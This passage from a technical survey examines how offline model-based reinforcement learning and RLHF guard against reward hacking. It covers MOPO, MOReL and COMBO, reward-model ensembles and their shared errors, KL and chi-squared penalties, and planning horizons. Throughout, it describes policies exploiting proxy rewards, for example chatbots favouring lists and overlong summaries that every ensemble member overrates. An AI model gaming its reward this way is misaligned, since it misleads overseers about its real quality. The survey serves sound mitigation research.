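The guarantee assumes that u is never smaller than the model's true error. Let E(π) be the expected discounted sum of u when policy π is run in the model. With a suitable λ, the model's prediction of π's return is then wrong by at most λE(π). The penalized return, which is the prediction minus λE(π), is therefore never higher than the true return.

- It is never higher than the true return.
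- It is lower than the true return by at most 2λE(π).

MOPO picks the policy with the highest penalized return, so that policy's true return is at least J(π) − 2λE(π) for every other policy π. If some policy earns 10 and its λE(π) is 1, MOPO's policy earns at least 8. The policy that collected the data should have a small E(π), because the model was trained on its behaviour, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

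In practice, nobody has a u that is guaranteed to bound the error. Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict an average next state and a spread around it, and use the largest spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Each network learns its spread from the recordings, so the spread need not be large where there are no recordings.

MOPO still worked fairly well on the benchmarks of the time. On D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots, it scored higher than the same algorithm without the penalty in 11 of 12 settings. In a separate test, the agent had to learn to jump from recordings of a two-legged "half-cheetah" running. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. In the twelfth D4RL setting, which mixed expert recordings of a hopping robot with poorer ones,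 MOPO scored 24, the unpenalized version 56, and a policy that copied the recordings 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also remarks that MOPO often fails to match expert behaviour in its data.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces MOPO's sliding penalty with a cutoff. A detector labels a state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the model's prediction is within a distance α of the truth, and "unknown" otherwise. Any unknown pair sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. MOPO's policy may briefly cross a doubtful region if the reward beyond it outweighs the penalty, whereas reaching an unknown pair in MOReL effectively ends the episode.

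MOReL's main theorem says that the return in this pessimistic model can exceed the true return by at most

2γR_max α / (1 − γ)²,

plus a term for errors in the starting states, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The bound is weak at long horizons. If R_max is 1, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.01, it equals 198, although every return lies between −100 and 100. Bringing it down to 1 would take an α of about 0.00005. The theorem also puts a price on pessimism, which is higher the sooner the best policy would enter unknown territory. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the recordings can avoid a loss of roughly this kind.

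MOReL's practical detector trains four networks on the same recordings, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. It labels a state-action pair unknown when the largest gap between two networks' predictions exceeds a threshold. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, and the next best method led in 5. A version without the detector learned well at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could drop sharply after a few hundred updates. With the detector, learning was stable, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose far above the real return. Performance still depended on the quality of the recordings. On a walking robot, MOReL reached a return of 3,709 with recordings from a partly trained policy and 1,290 with recordings from an untrained one.

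### Conservative values

In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) object that uncertainty estimates from deep networks are often unreliable, especially on tasks that require behaviour unlike the recordings. Their method trains a value function, Q, on recorded transitions and on rollouts from the learned model. The training objective includes a term, weighted by β, that lowers Q on state-action pairs from the rollouts and raises it on pairs from the recordings.

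The effect is easiest to see if the algorithm stores a separate value for every pair and solves each update exactly. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that each update lowers Q(s, a) by

β × [ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)] / m(s, a),

where ρ is how often the pair occurs in the rollouts, d is how often it occurs in the recordings, and m is how often it occurs in the combined training data. Suppose half of the training data come from each source. A pair that occurs only in rollouts loses 2β, whether the model is right or wrong about it. A pair that is equally common in both loses nothing, and one that makes up 10% of the recordings but 2% of the rollouts gains about 1.3β.

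Yu and colleagues prove that COMBO optimizes a lower bound on the policy's true return, apart from sampling error, without assuming that some u bounds the model's error. It instead uses the difference between the two frequencies to detect where the policy has moved away from the data. This would not protect against a model that is wrong about common behaviour, such as one trained on mislabelled recordings. COMBO had the highest score in 9 of 12 D4RL settings and did best on the tasks that required new behaviour. COMBO also tuned its own hyperparameters, including β, without trial runs in the real environment.

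These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the designs are still in use. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty, MOReL's pessimistic model and COMBO's policy update as parts that a designer can combine. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that truncating rollouts by its rule amounts to planning in a model like MOReL's.

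### Pessimism about rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a theoretical argument for pessimism about learned rewards. It assumes that an answer's true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. On some problems, when the reward model is trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method, a policy that always gives the answer with the highest learned score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic version lowers the scores of answers that the comparisons seldom cover. Under an assumption about that coverage, its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) as the number of comparisons n grows.

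The usual method can overrate an answer that labelers have rarely compared with others. Suppose they have compared answers A and B hundreds of times, but have compared answer C only once, with A. C is worse than A by 1 point, so it has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the data put no upper limit on its score, since a higher score always makes the recorded choice more probable. C then receives the highest score that training allows, and the policy gives C from then on. More comparisons of A and B would not help. A pessimistic estimate uses the lowest score for C that is reasonably consistent with the data, which is well below A's.

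Large reward models have no simple formula for the range of scores consistent with their data, so researchers use ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train k reward models and combine their scores R₁, …, R_k in one of two pessimistic ways:

worst-case: the smallest of R₁, …, R_k

variance-penalized: mean(R) − λ × variance(R).

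The second formula is MOPO's penalized reward, with the variance across reward models in place of u.

Suppose two reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5. Only the first model overrates the second answer, but both overrate the third.

| Answer | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Worst-case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
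| Bad, one model fooled | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bad, both models fooled | 0.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

If a policy can give only the first two answers, model 1 on its own ranks the bad one higher. The mean does too, by a small margin, but both pessimistic scores rank the sound answer higher. Once the third answer is available, it ranks highest under the mean and both pessimistic scores. The two models' scores for it differ no more than their scores for the sound answer, so there is no extra disagreement to penalize.

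Coste and colleagues tested the formulas in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller proxies. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither pessimistic score led to overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model.

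Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic scores reduced it, but preventing it also required a small penalty on KL divergence. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five networks five times each. The five networks had been pretrained on general text with different random seeds. The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. On a summarization task, for instance, the smallest ones averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining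 runs chose different answers more than half the time.

Differences in pretraining made the ensembles better. In best-of-n tests on the summarization task, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the initial policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the selecting. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members did not. Yet training against the second kind of ensemble still produced clear reward hacking:

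- A chatbot trained for helpfulness gave about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much more from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate the same way. In the summary preference data, for example, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but the trained policy's summaries were much longer than either. Coste and colleagues may have seen better results because randomly reversed labels contain no such pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues also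 note that methods like the pessimistic estimator of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao account only for the limited number of comparisons, not for uncertainty about the features learned in pretraining.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the shared-error objection into mathematical form. Suppose J judges score an answer, each with an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

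σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

and, if the judges have no constant offsets from one another, the expected variance of their scores around that average is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

An uncertainty penalty measures disagreement among judges, which can shrink even as their average becomes less reliable. Suppose four judges each have an error variance of σ². If their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 0.25σ² and their disagreement is 0.75σ². If their errors have a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.9, the error variance of the average rises nearly fourfold, to 0.925σ², while the disagreement falls tenfold, to 0.075σ². Adding judges would barely help, since the error variance can never go below ρσ². In an audit of small reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

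No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If four judges all give an answer a score of 4, the answer may deserve 4, or it may deserve 0 and every judge overrated it by 4. The scores are the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an answer key.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer turns this shared error into a loss. If the errors are no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, the score of the best of K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the average's error. This limit excludes any offset common to all answers to the prompt. For K = 1,000, it is 1.9σ when the panel's errors are independent and 3.6σ when ρ is 0.9. The proof also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same condition as the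 search adapts. Afrin and Shihab warn that training a policy against the panel can break this condition.

Afrin and Shihab compared ways to combine five judges by having a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answer chosen by an uncertainty-penalized score was correct 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the plain average and 7.5% for the best single judge. These differences are too small to rank the rules, so the test gives no evidence that penalizing disagreement beats averaging. It could have detected only a large effect, because the model solved only about 3% of problems on a typical attempt. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that estimated uncertainty in language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors.

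*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a much stronger effect. Its method discounts a reward when an ensemble of value functions disagrees or when annotators give inconsistent ratings. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and kept simulated robots on task. The annotators were also simulated, and the experiments did not involve language models. The method assumes that the expected size of the reward error is below some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. A bad answer that every judge confidently overrates violates that assumption. The result therefore shows what a penalty can achieve when uncertainty tracks error, but not that uncertainty tracks error in a chatbot's reward model.

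### Whether the premise carries over

MOPO's formula applies to both dynamics models and reward models with almost no changes. It assumes that uncertainty is high where the model is wrong, an assumption better supported for the dynamics of simple robots than for rewards.

How well disagreement within an ensemble reveals errors depends partly on how much the members have in common before training. The four networks in MOReL's world-model ensemble were small and started from separate random weights. The five reward models of Coste and colleagues all started from the same pretrained language model, and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that sharing pretraining makes members more likely to make the same mistakes. World models may lose their advantage, because many newer ones predict in the latent space of a frozen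 pretrained encoder. If all members use the same encoder, and it gives two different situations nearly the same latent state, no member can distinguish them, and the ensemble has the same weakness as reward models that share a pretraining run.

The other reason is that recorded transitions usually show what really happened, while preference data can be wrong in a consistent direction. A world model's errors therefore lie mostly in the gaps between recordings, where separately trained networks have at least some chance of disagreeing. But if labelers reward confident answers whether or not they are correct, every ensemble member learns the same preference, and more comparisons make the members agree more closely. Recordings can also be consistently wrong. Five predictors trained on the mislabelled Wall data learned the same error. This may explain why Tian and colleagues' penalty on the predictors'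 disagreement closed only about half of the gap to a model with corrected labels, and why their novelty scores barely detected bad plans.

Several networks can make the same prediction even where the training data have a gap. If they are trained only on moves along open corridors, they may all learn that every move shifts the agent one cell, and they will then all predict that it can move through a wall.

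Errors shared across an ensemble matter more when the optimizer searches harder. Suppose a designer uses the lowest score from five reward models, each of which overrates 5% of bad answers. If the errors are independent, all five models overrate the same bad answer about once in 3 million, so even a search through 1,000 bad answers will almost never find one. Now suppose that 1% of bad answers have a feature that every model overrates. A search through 100 bad answers finds at least one of these 63% of the time, and a search through 1,000 almost always does, whether the ensemble has five models or fifty. The same arithmetic applies to a planner that rolls out thousands of action sequences for one decision. MOReL's results show that shared errors were not a serious problem for a small set of simulated robots, but the lists and overlong summaries show that policies can find and exploit such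 errors in reward models.

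## Keeping behaviour close to a reference policy

An ensemble cannot penalize an error that all its members share. A designer can still keep the optimizer away from such errors by limiting how far its behaviour moves from a reference policy, such as the chatbot before reward training or the policy that produced a robot's recordings. This method relies on the proxy being more accurate for behaviour that is common under the reference policy, since the proxy's training data usually came from similar behaviour. It does not require an estimate of where the proxy is wrong.

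### The KL penalty and early stopping

For a chatbot, the usual method is to choose the policy π that maximizes

(average of r̂(x, y) over answers y drawn from π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r̂ is the reward model's score and π₀ is the reference policy. The best policy has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise 2.7-fold at β = 1 and about 55-fold at β = 0.25.

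Suppose the reference policy gives a sound answer 50% of the time, a dull one 49.9% of the time and a convincing but wrong one 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 4, but their true values are 1, 0 and −2.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
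| 0.5 | 2.38 | 2.18 | −0.32 |
| 0.25 | 6.87 | 3.99 | −1.99 |

The wrong answer scores 4 in every row. The penalty limits how strongly the policy responds to that score, whereas a pessimistic estimate is meant to lower the score itself. The penalty also doesn't depend on an answer's quality. If the reference policy gave an excellent answer only 0.1% of the time, the penalty would hold it back just as much as the wrong one.

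Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while training a policy against a reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters. Whatever the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence. A penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward, so the proxy overestimated the policy's quality by more. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

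They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving far from the most recent policy, which slows the drift from the initial one. They do not know why this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

If a KL penalty works like early stopping, it can prevent a fall in gold reward, but someone still has to choose the stopping point. The right penalty also depends on the proxy, since Coste and colleagues needed a much smaller penalty with an ensemble than with a single reward model. Aouad and colleagues' law describes only how the stopping point should change with more data.

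### Heavy-tailed errors

A policy's reward can change substantially even when the KL divergence is small. Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny but well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves an extreme version of this for heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

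By the theorem, if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any KL budget ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. The proof constructs such a policy.

1. Pick a high threshold t and separate the reference policy's answers into those that score above t and the rest.
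2. Raise the total probability of the high-scoring answers to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.
3. Each of these answers scores more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the reference policy's original probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

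The constant c can be arbitrarily large, so the proxy gain has no limit. The result covers language models because they generate an answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error. The error follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has power-law tails and a standard deviation of about 1.73. A policy usually behaves like the reference policy, but occasionally it draws only from the reference policy's answers whose error is above a threshold t. In each row of the table, how often it does this is set so that the average proxy reward rises by exactly 10.

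| Error of the favoured answers | How often the policy gives them | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 6.7% | 0.67 |
| Above 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.097 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.013 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.0067% | 0.0016 |

The average true value is the same in every row because the policy selects answers only by their errors, which are independent of true value. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a proxy gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 16.7 nats, and a divergence of 0.0016 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.1.

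The theorem proves that such policies exist but leaves open whether training would find them. In the last row, the reference policy gives an answer with a large enough error about once in 900 trillion tries, so such an answer would practically never come up in training on sampled answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also acknowledges that training with a KL penalty will more likely raise both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true value could also rise.

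The researchers are more worried about the common practice of holding the KL divergence near a fixed target during training. They consider a policy that can change the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme its hacks are. To raise the proxy reward further at the same KL divergence, the policy can make its hacks more extreme, but it must then either hack less often or lower the quality of its other answers. Once the average reward is large, hacking less often reduces it a lot, while lowering quality reduces it only a little. The researchers therefore think true value will probably fall back to the reference policy's level.

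To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for the chatbot's texts. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

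Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by less than 0.03. They conclude that the models appear light-tailed. A light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but does not prove it, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

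A KL penalty can fail even when the proxy's errors have light tails, because light tails guarantee a rising true value only when the errors are independent of that value. The paper's counterexample is a proxy that scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but has normally distributed errors on answers with true values between −1 and 1. Almost all the highest-scoring answers then come from this middle group, so selecting hard for the proxy never raises the true value much above 1. The researchers suspect that this general kind of dependence explains the declines in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. A bounded reward also rules out the theorem's unlimited gains, but Wang's AI judges gave scores between 0 and 1 and still came to accept most wrong answers.

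### Occupancy measures and χ² divergence

*Correlated Proxies* argues that a KL penalty on actions can miss large changes in behaviour when an agent takes many steps. One of its test environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, while the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at any moment, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

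Small differences in the probability of an action can also accumulate over many steps. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor for 100 steps, and at each step the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of turning into an unmapped side room. If a new policy has a 2% chance instead, the two policies differ by only 0.04 nats at each step, but the new policy enters an unmapped room in 87% of runs, compared with about 10% for the reference policy.

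*Correlated Proxies* compares the learned and reference policies by their visit counts, or occupancy measures. It proves that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on action distributions and on occupancy measures are equivalent. They will probably differ when developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

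The paper also replaces KL with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. If μ is the new policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ is the reference policy's,

χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = the average, over state-action pairs drawn from μ, of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio instead. A pair that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 0.67 to 0.0016 as the favoured answers get rarer, while χ² rises from about 4,000 to about 4 million, so a χ² penalty would prevent that policy.

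The case for χ² rests on a bound. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, and let g be the improvement in proxy reward over the reference policy. Measure each reward's improvement in units of its own standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

improvement in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1.56, the true reward must improve by at least 0.31. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the bound would be negative, so it would not guarantee an improvement. The bound also assumes that the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the reference policy could visit.

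The paper tested the idea in five environments with hackable proxies. Besides the glucose simulator, they were:

- a traffic simulator, where the proxy was average speed and the unrestrained policy blocked highway on-ramps;
- a pandemic simulator, where the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions;
- a chatbot trained on a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward;
- a grid world, where a robot could raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered.

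To estimate the occupancy ratio, the algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs. It then subtracts from the proxy reward a penalty based on that network's output. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. The occupancy penalties shown use state-action pairs. The paper has no separate runs of them for the chatbot, where they are equivalent to action penalties.

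| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
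| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. Penalizing differences in occupancy instead of actions made a large difference on the glucose task, where action penalties did no better than the reference policy. Switching from KL to χ² mattered much less, except in the grid world. The chatbot's gain from χ² was 0.13, smaller than the spread between the KL runs. On the pandemic task, no method came close to training on the true reward, so staying near the reference policy avoided harm but gave up most of the possible improvement. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a designer could not do in practice.

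Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train a policy to do well under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They solve for the worst case exactly, which gives a sharper bound in the same units:

improvement in true reward ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.31 to 0.35. The new bound is never lower than the old one, but both become positive at the same point, g = √((1 − r²) χ²). The sharper bound therefore guarantees a larger gain but does not rule out reward hacking in any additional cases.

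Liu and colleagues also found that the original algorithm gave the second network too few updates, so the policy still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never did. Training that network more thoroughly greatly reduced such visits and improved the worst-case reward, even without the new objective. The network's output is a learned estimate, and errors in it can make the policy seem closer to the reference than it is. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network did not detect any policy visiting pairs that the reference policy never did, but Liu and colleagues say it may have missed such visits.

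In their tests, their method had better worst-case rewards than the original and remained competitive on true reward. The first result is less surprising because their method optimizes worst-case reward. They also scored the policies for the traffic and pandemic tasks on 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlations, and their policies had higher averages and lower variance over a wide range of correlations. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features shows which features a policy is most likely to neglect, but it lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

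### Reference behaviour for planners

The closed form for the chatbot applies to planners too. Let p(a) be a reference distribution over action sequences and C(a) the planning cost of a sequence. The distribution that minimizes the average planning cost plus λ times the KL divergence from p gives each sequence a probability proportional to

p(a) × exp(−C(a)/λ).

MPPI weights its sampled sequences in this way, so λ plays the same role as β. The penalty's effect depends on p. If p is random noise around the previous plan, the penalty keeps the search near its starting point, which may be far from the recordings. If p is a policy copied from demonstrations, the penalty favours behaviour similar to the demonstrations. Bakshi and Bose's drawer planner sampled around such a policy. When it favoured high-scoring plans only weakly, it avoided failure but did not improve on the copied policy.

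Other planners penalize each action to which a learned policy assigns low probability. This could stop the maze agent from walking into walls, since nobody in the recordings did so. It would not help the warehouse robot that learned that doors open when it drives at them, because driving at doors is common in its recordings. The learned policy also computes these probabilities from states that the world model predicted, so after one wrong prediction, the penalties for later actions are based on states the agent will never reach.

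In 2019, Boney and colleagues proposed a penalty that covers states as well as actions. They train a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes artificially added noise, on short windows of recorded states and actions. The network barely changes familiar windows but shifts unfamiliar ones toward the recordings, so the planner penalizes a plan in proportion to how far the network shifts its windows. In the maze, a window in which the agent passes through a wall would look unusual even if each state looked normal. But the method cannot detect a wrong prediction that resembles the recordings, such as a locked door swinging open.

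In offline reinforcement learning, many algorithms constrain the learned policy to the actions or state-action pairs in the recorded data. COMBO's value penalty works in a similar way. *Correlated Proxies* notes that these constraints address a shortage of data, whereas reward hacking comes from a wrong reward, and leaves open whether offline algorithms would prevent reward hacking. A constraint suits a world model whose errors lie outside the recorded data, but it does little about an AI judge that already accepts the untrained policy's mistakes.

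A small change of action can therefore still take a planner to a badly modelled state, and an occupancy penalty is harder to apply to a planner than in the five environments above. The algorithm in *Correlated Proxies* runs the policy in the environment and compares the states it visits with those the reference policy visits. A planner has only predicted states before it acts. If its model wrongly predicts a normal journey, the predicted occupancy measure stays close to the reference even though the real one moves away from it. Tian and colleagues' novelty scores failed for a similar reason.

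### Conservative training before online adaptation

A reference policy may come from an earlier round of training. Developers often train a chatbot on a fixed set of preferences first and then continue training it online against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second stage exploits the reward model more when the first stage stays close to its own reference policy.

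In one experiment, three policies were trained from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each policy used a different value of DPO's β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. Each policy was then trained online on GSM8K mathematics problems, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The true objective was the share of exactly correct answers.

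The researchers divided the proxy and true rewards by the size of their starting values and defined the Goodhart gap as the scaled proxy reward minus the scaled true reward. They measured hacking damage by summing the gap over training wherever it was positive. The damage was 31.1 at β = 0.310, 43.0 at β = 1.000 and 145.8 at β = 2.379, and disagreement among the reward models also rose with β. They propose that more conservative training leaves the policy with less varied answers, and that online training then concentrates its updates in the reward models' blind spots.

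The evidence for this is weak. The experiment has three conditions on one task, with no repeated runs or error bars. The perfect rank correlation means little, because three numbers fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six. The paper bases its recommended β of about 1.08 on a power law with three adjustable parameters, fitted to three points, so the curve fits exactly whether or not the law is right.

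The damage measure is also hard to interpret. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that the proxy had risen less than the true reward, relative to their starting values. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because one of the starting rewards used as divisors was close to zero. The measure ignores negative gaps, and each run has its own scale, so the three totals may not be comparable.

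The proposed mechanism is also weakly supported. The policies' answers were almost equally varied in all three conditions, with an entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82. More conservative policies gave answers closer to the reward models' training data, not further away. The paper's proof is meant to show that entropy falls as β rises, but it ends up deriving the opposite. That result agrees with the first table in this section, where a small β concentrates the policy on one answer.

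β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the online stage, so the three runs differed in both stages. Even if the damage did rise with β, the experiment could not attribute it to the offline training. A test of the paradox would have to keep the online penalty fixed, vary only the offline β and repeat each condition several times.

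## Shorter planning horizons

A reference policy limits how an agent behaves, while a shorter horizon limits how far ahead its choices depend on predictions. The horizon matters because small errors accumulate over a long rollout. Researchers use "short horizon" for four different changes:

- a lower discount factor in the planner, which makes distant rewards count for less;
- short model rollouts, which stop the world model after a few steps and usually leave the rest of the return to a learned value function;
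- frequent replanning, in which the agent executes only the start of a plan before it observes the real state and plans again;
- myopic training, which reinforces each step only by that step's own reward, whatever happens later.

Lower discounting, short rollouts and replanning are remedies for errors in the dynamics. Myopic training is a remedy for errors in the reward.

### Planning with scarce data

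Jiang and colleagues formalized planner overfitting in 2015 and showed that an agent with little data can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designer cares about. They measured the planning loss, which is the value the agent loses, judged by the designer's discount factor, when it plans in the learned model.

Their upper limit on this loss has two parts. One is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, which is at most the largest possible reward times the difference between the two effective horizons. The other comes from sampling error and shrinks as the data grow. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that this second part depends on how many policies could be optimal under some possible dynamics. With a discount factor of 0, the same policy is best whatever the dynamics are, so chance patterns in the data cannot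 mislead the planner. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be optimal.

Suppose a robot can take a reward of 1 now or enter one of 20 corridors. Each corridor has a 10% chance of leading to a reward of 4 five steps later, and the robot's model estimates this chance from three recorded trips per corridor. At γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 4 × 0.9⁵, or 2.36, so a corridor looks better than the immediate reward if at least two of its three trips succeeded. This happens by luck for 2.8% of corridors, and for at least one of the 20 in 43% of datasets. At γ = 0.7, the later reward is worth at most 0.67, so the robot always takes the immediate reward. It would do so even if a corridor really succeeded 90% of the time. With 100 recorded trips per corridor, a corridor almost never looks better than the immediate reward by luck, and γ = 0.9 becomes the better choice.

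Experiments in the 2018 paper fit this pattern, with intermediate discount factors working best and the best value rising as the model learned from more trajectories. *POMRL* (2022) reports the same effect when the learner received part of the true transition model in advance. The advice assumes that more data make the model more accurate, which was not true of the mislabelled Wall recordings.

### The safe horizon

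*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* connects the horizon to value inversions. It calls two transition models ε-exploitable if one policy beats another by more than ε under the first model and loses to it by more than ε under the second. The accuracy of the learned model enters through δ, the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state probabilities for any state and action. This distance is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

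H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

No inversion can exceed ε on any set of policies if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter condition, that the effective horizon be below √(ε/δ).

| Tolerated inversion ε | Worst model error δ | Safe horizon H | Largest discount factor | √(ε/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 | 10 |
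| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |

A planner that looks ten times further ahead needs a model about a hundred times more accurate.

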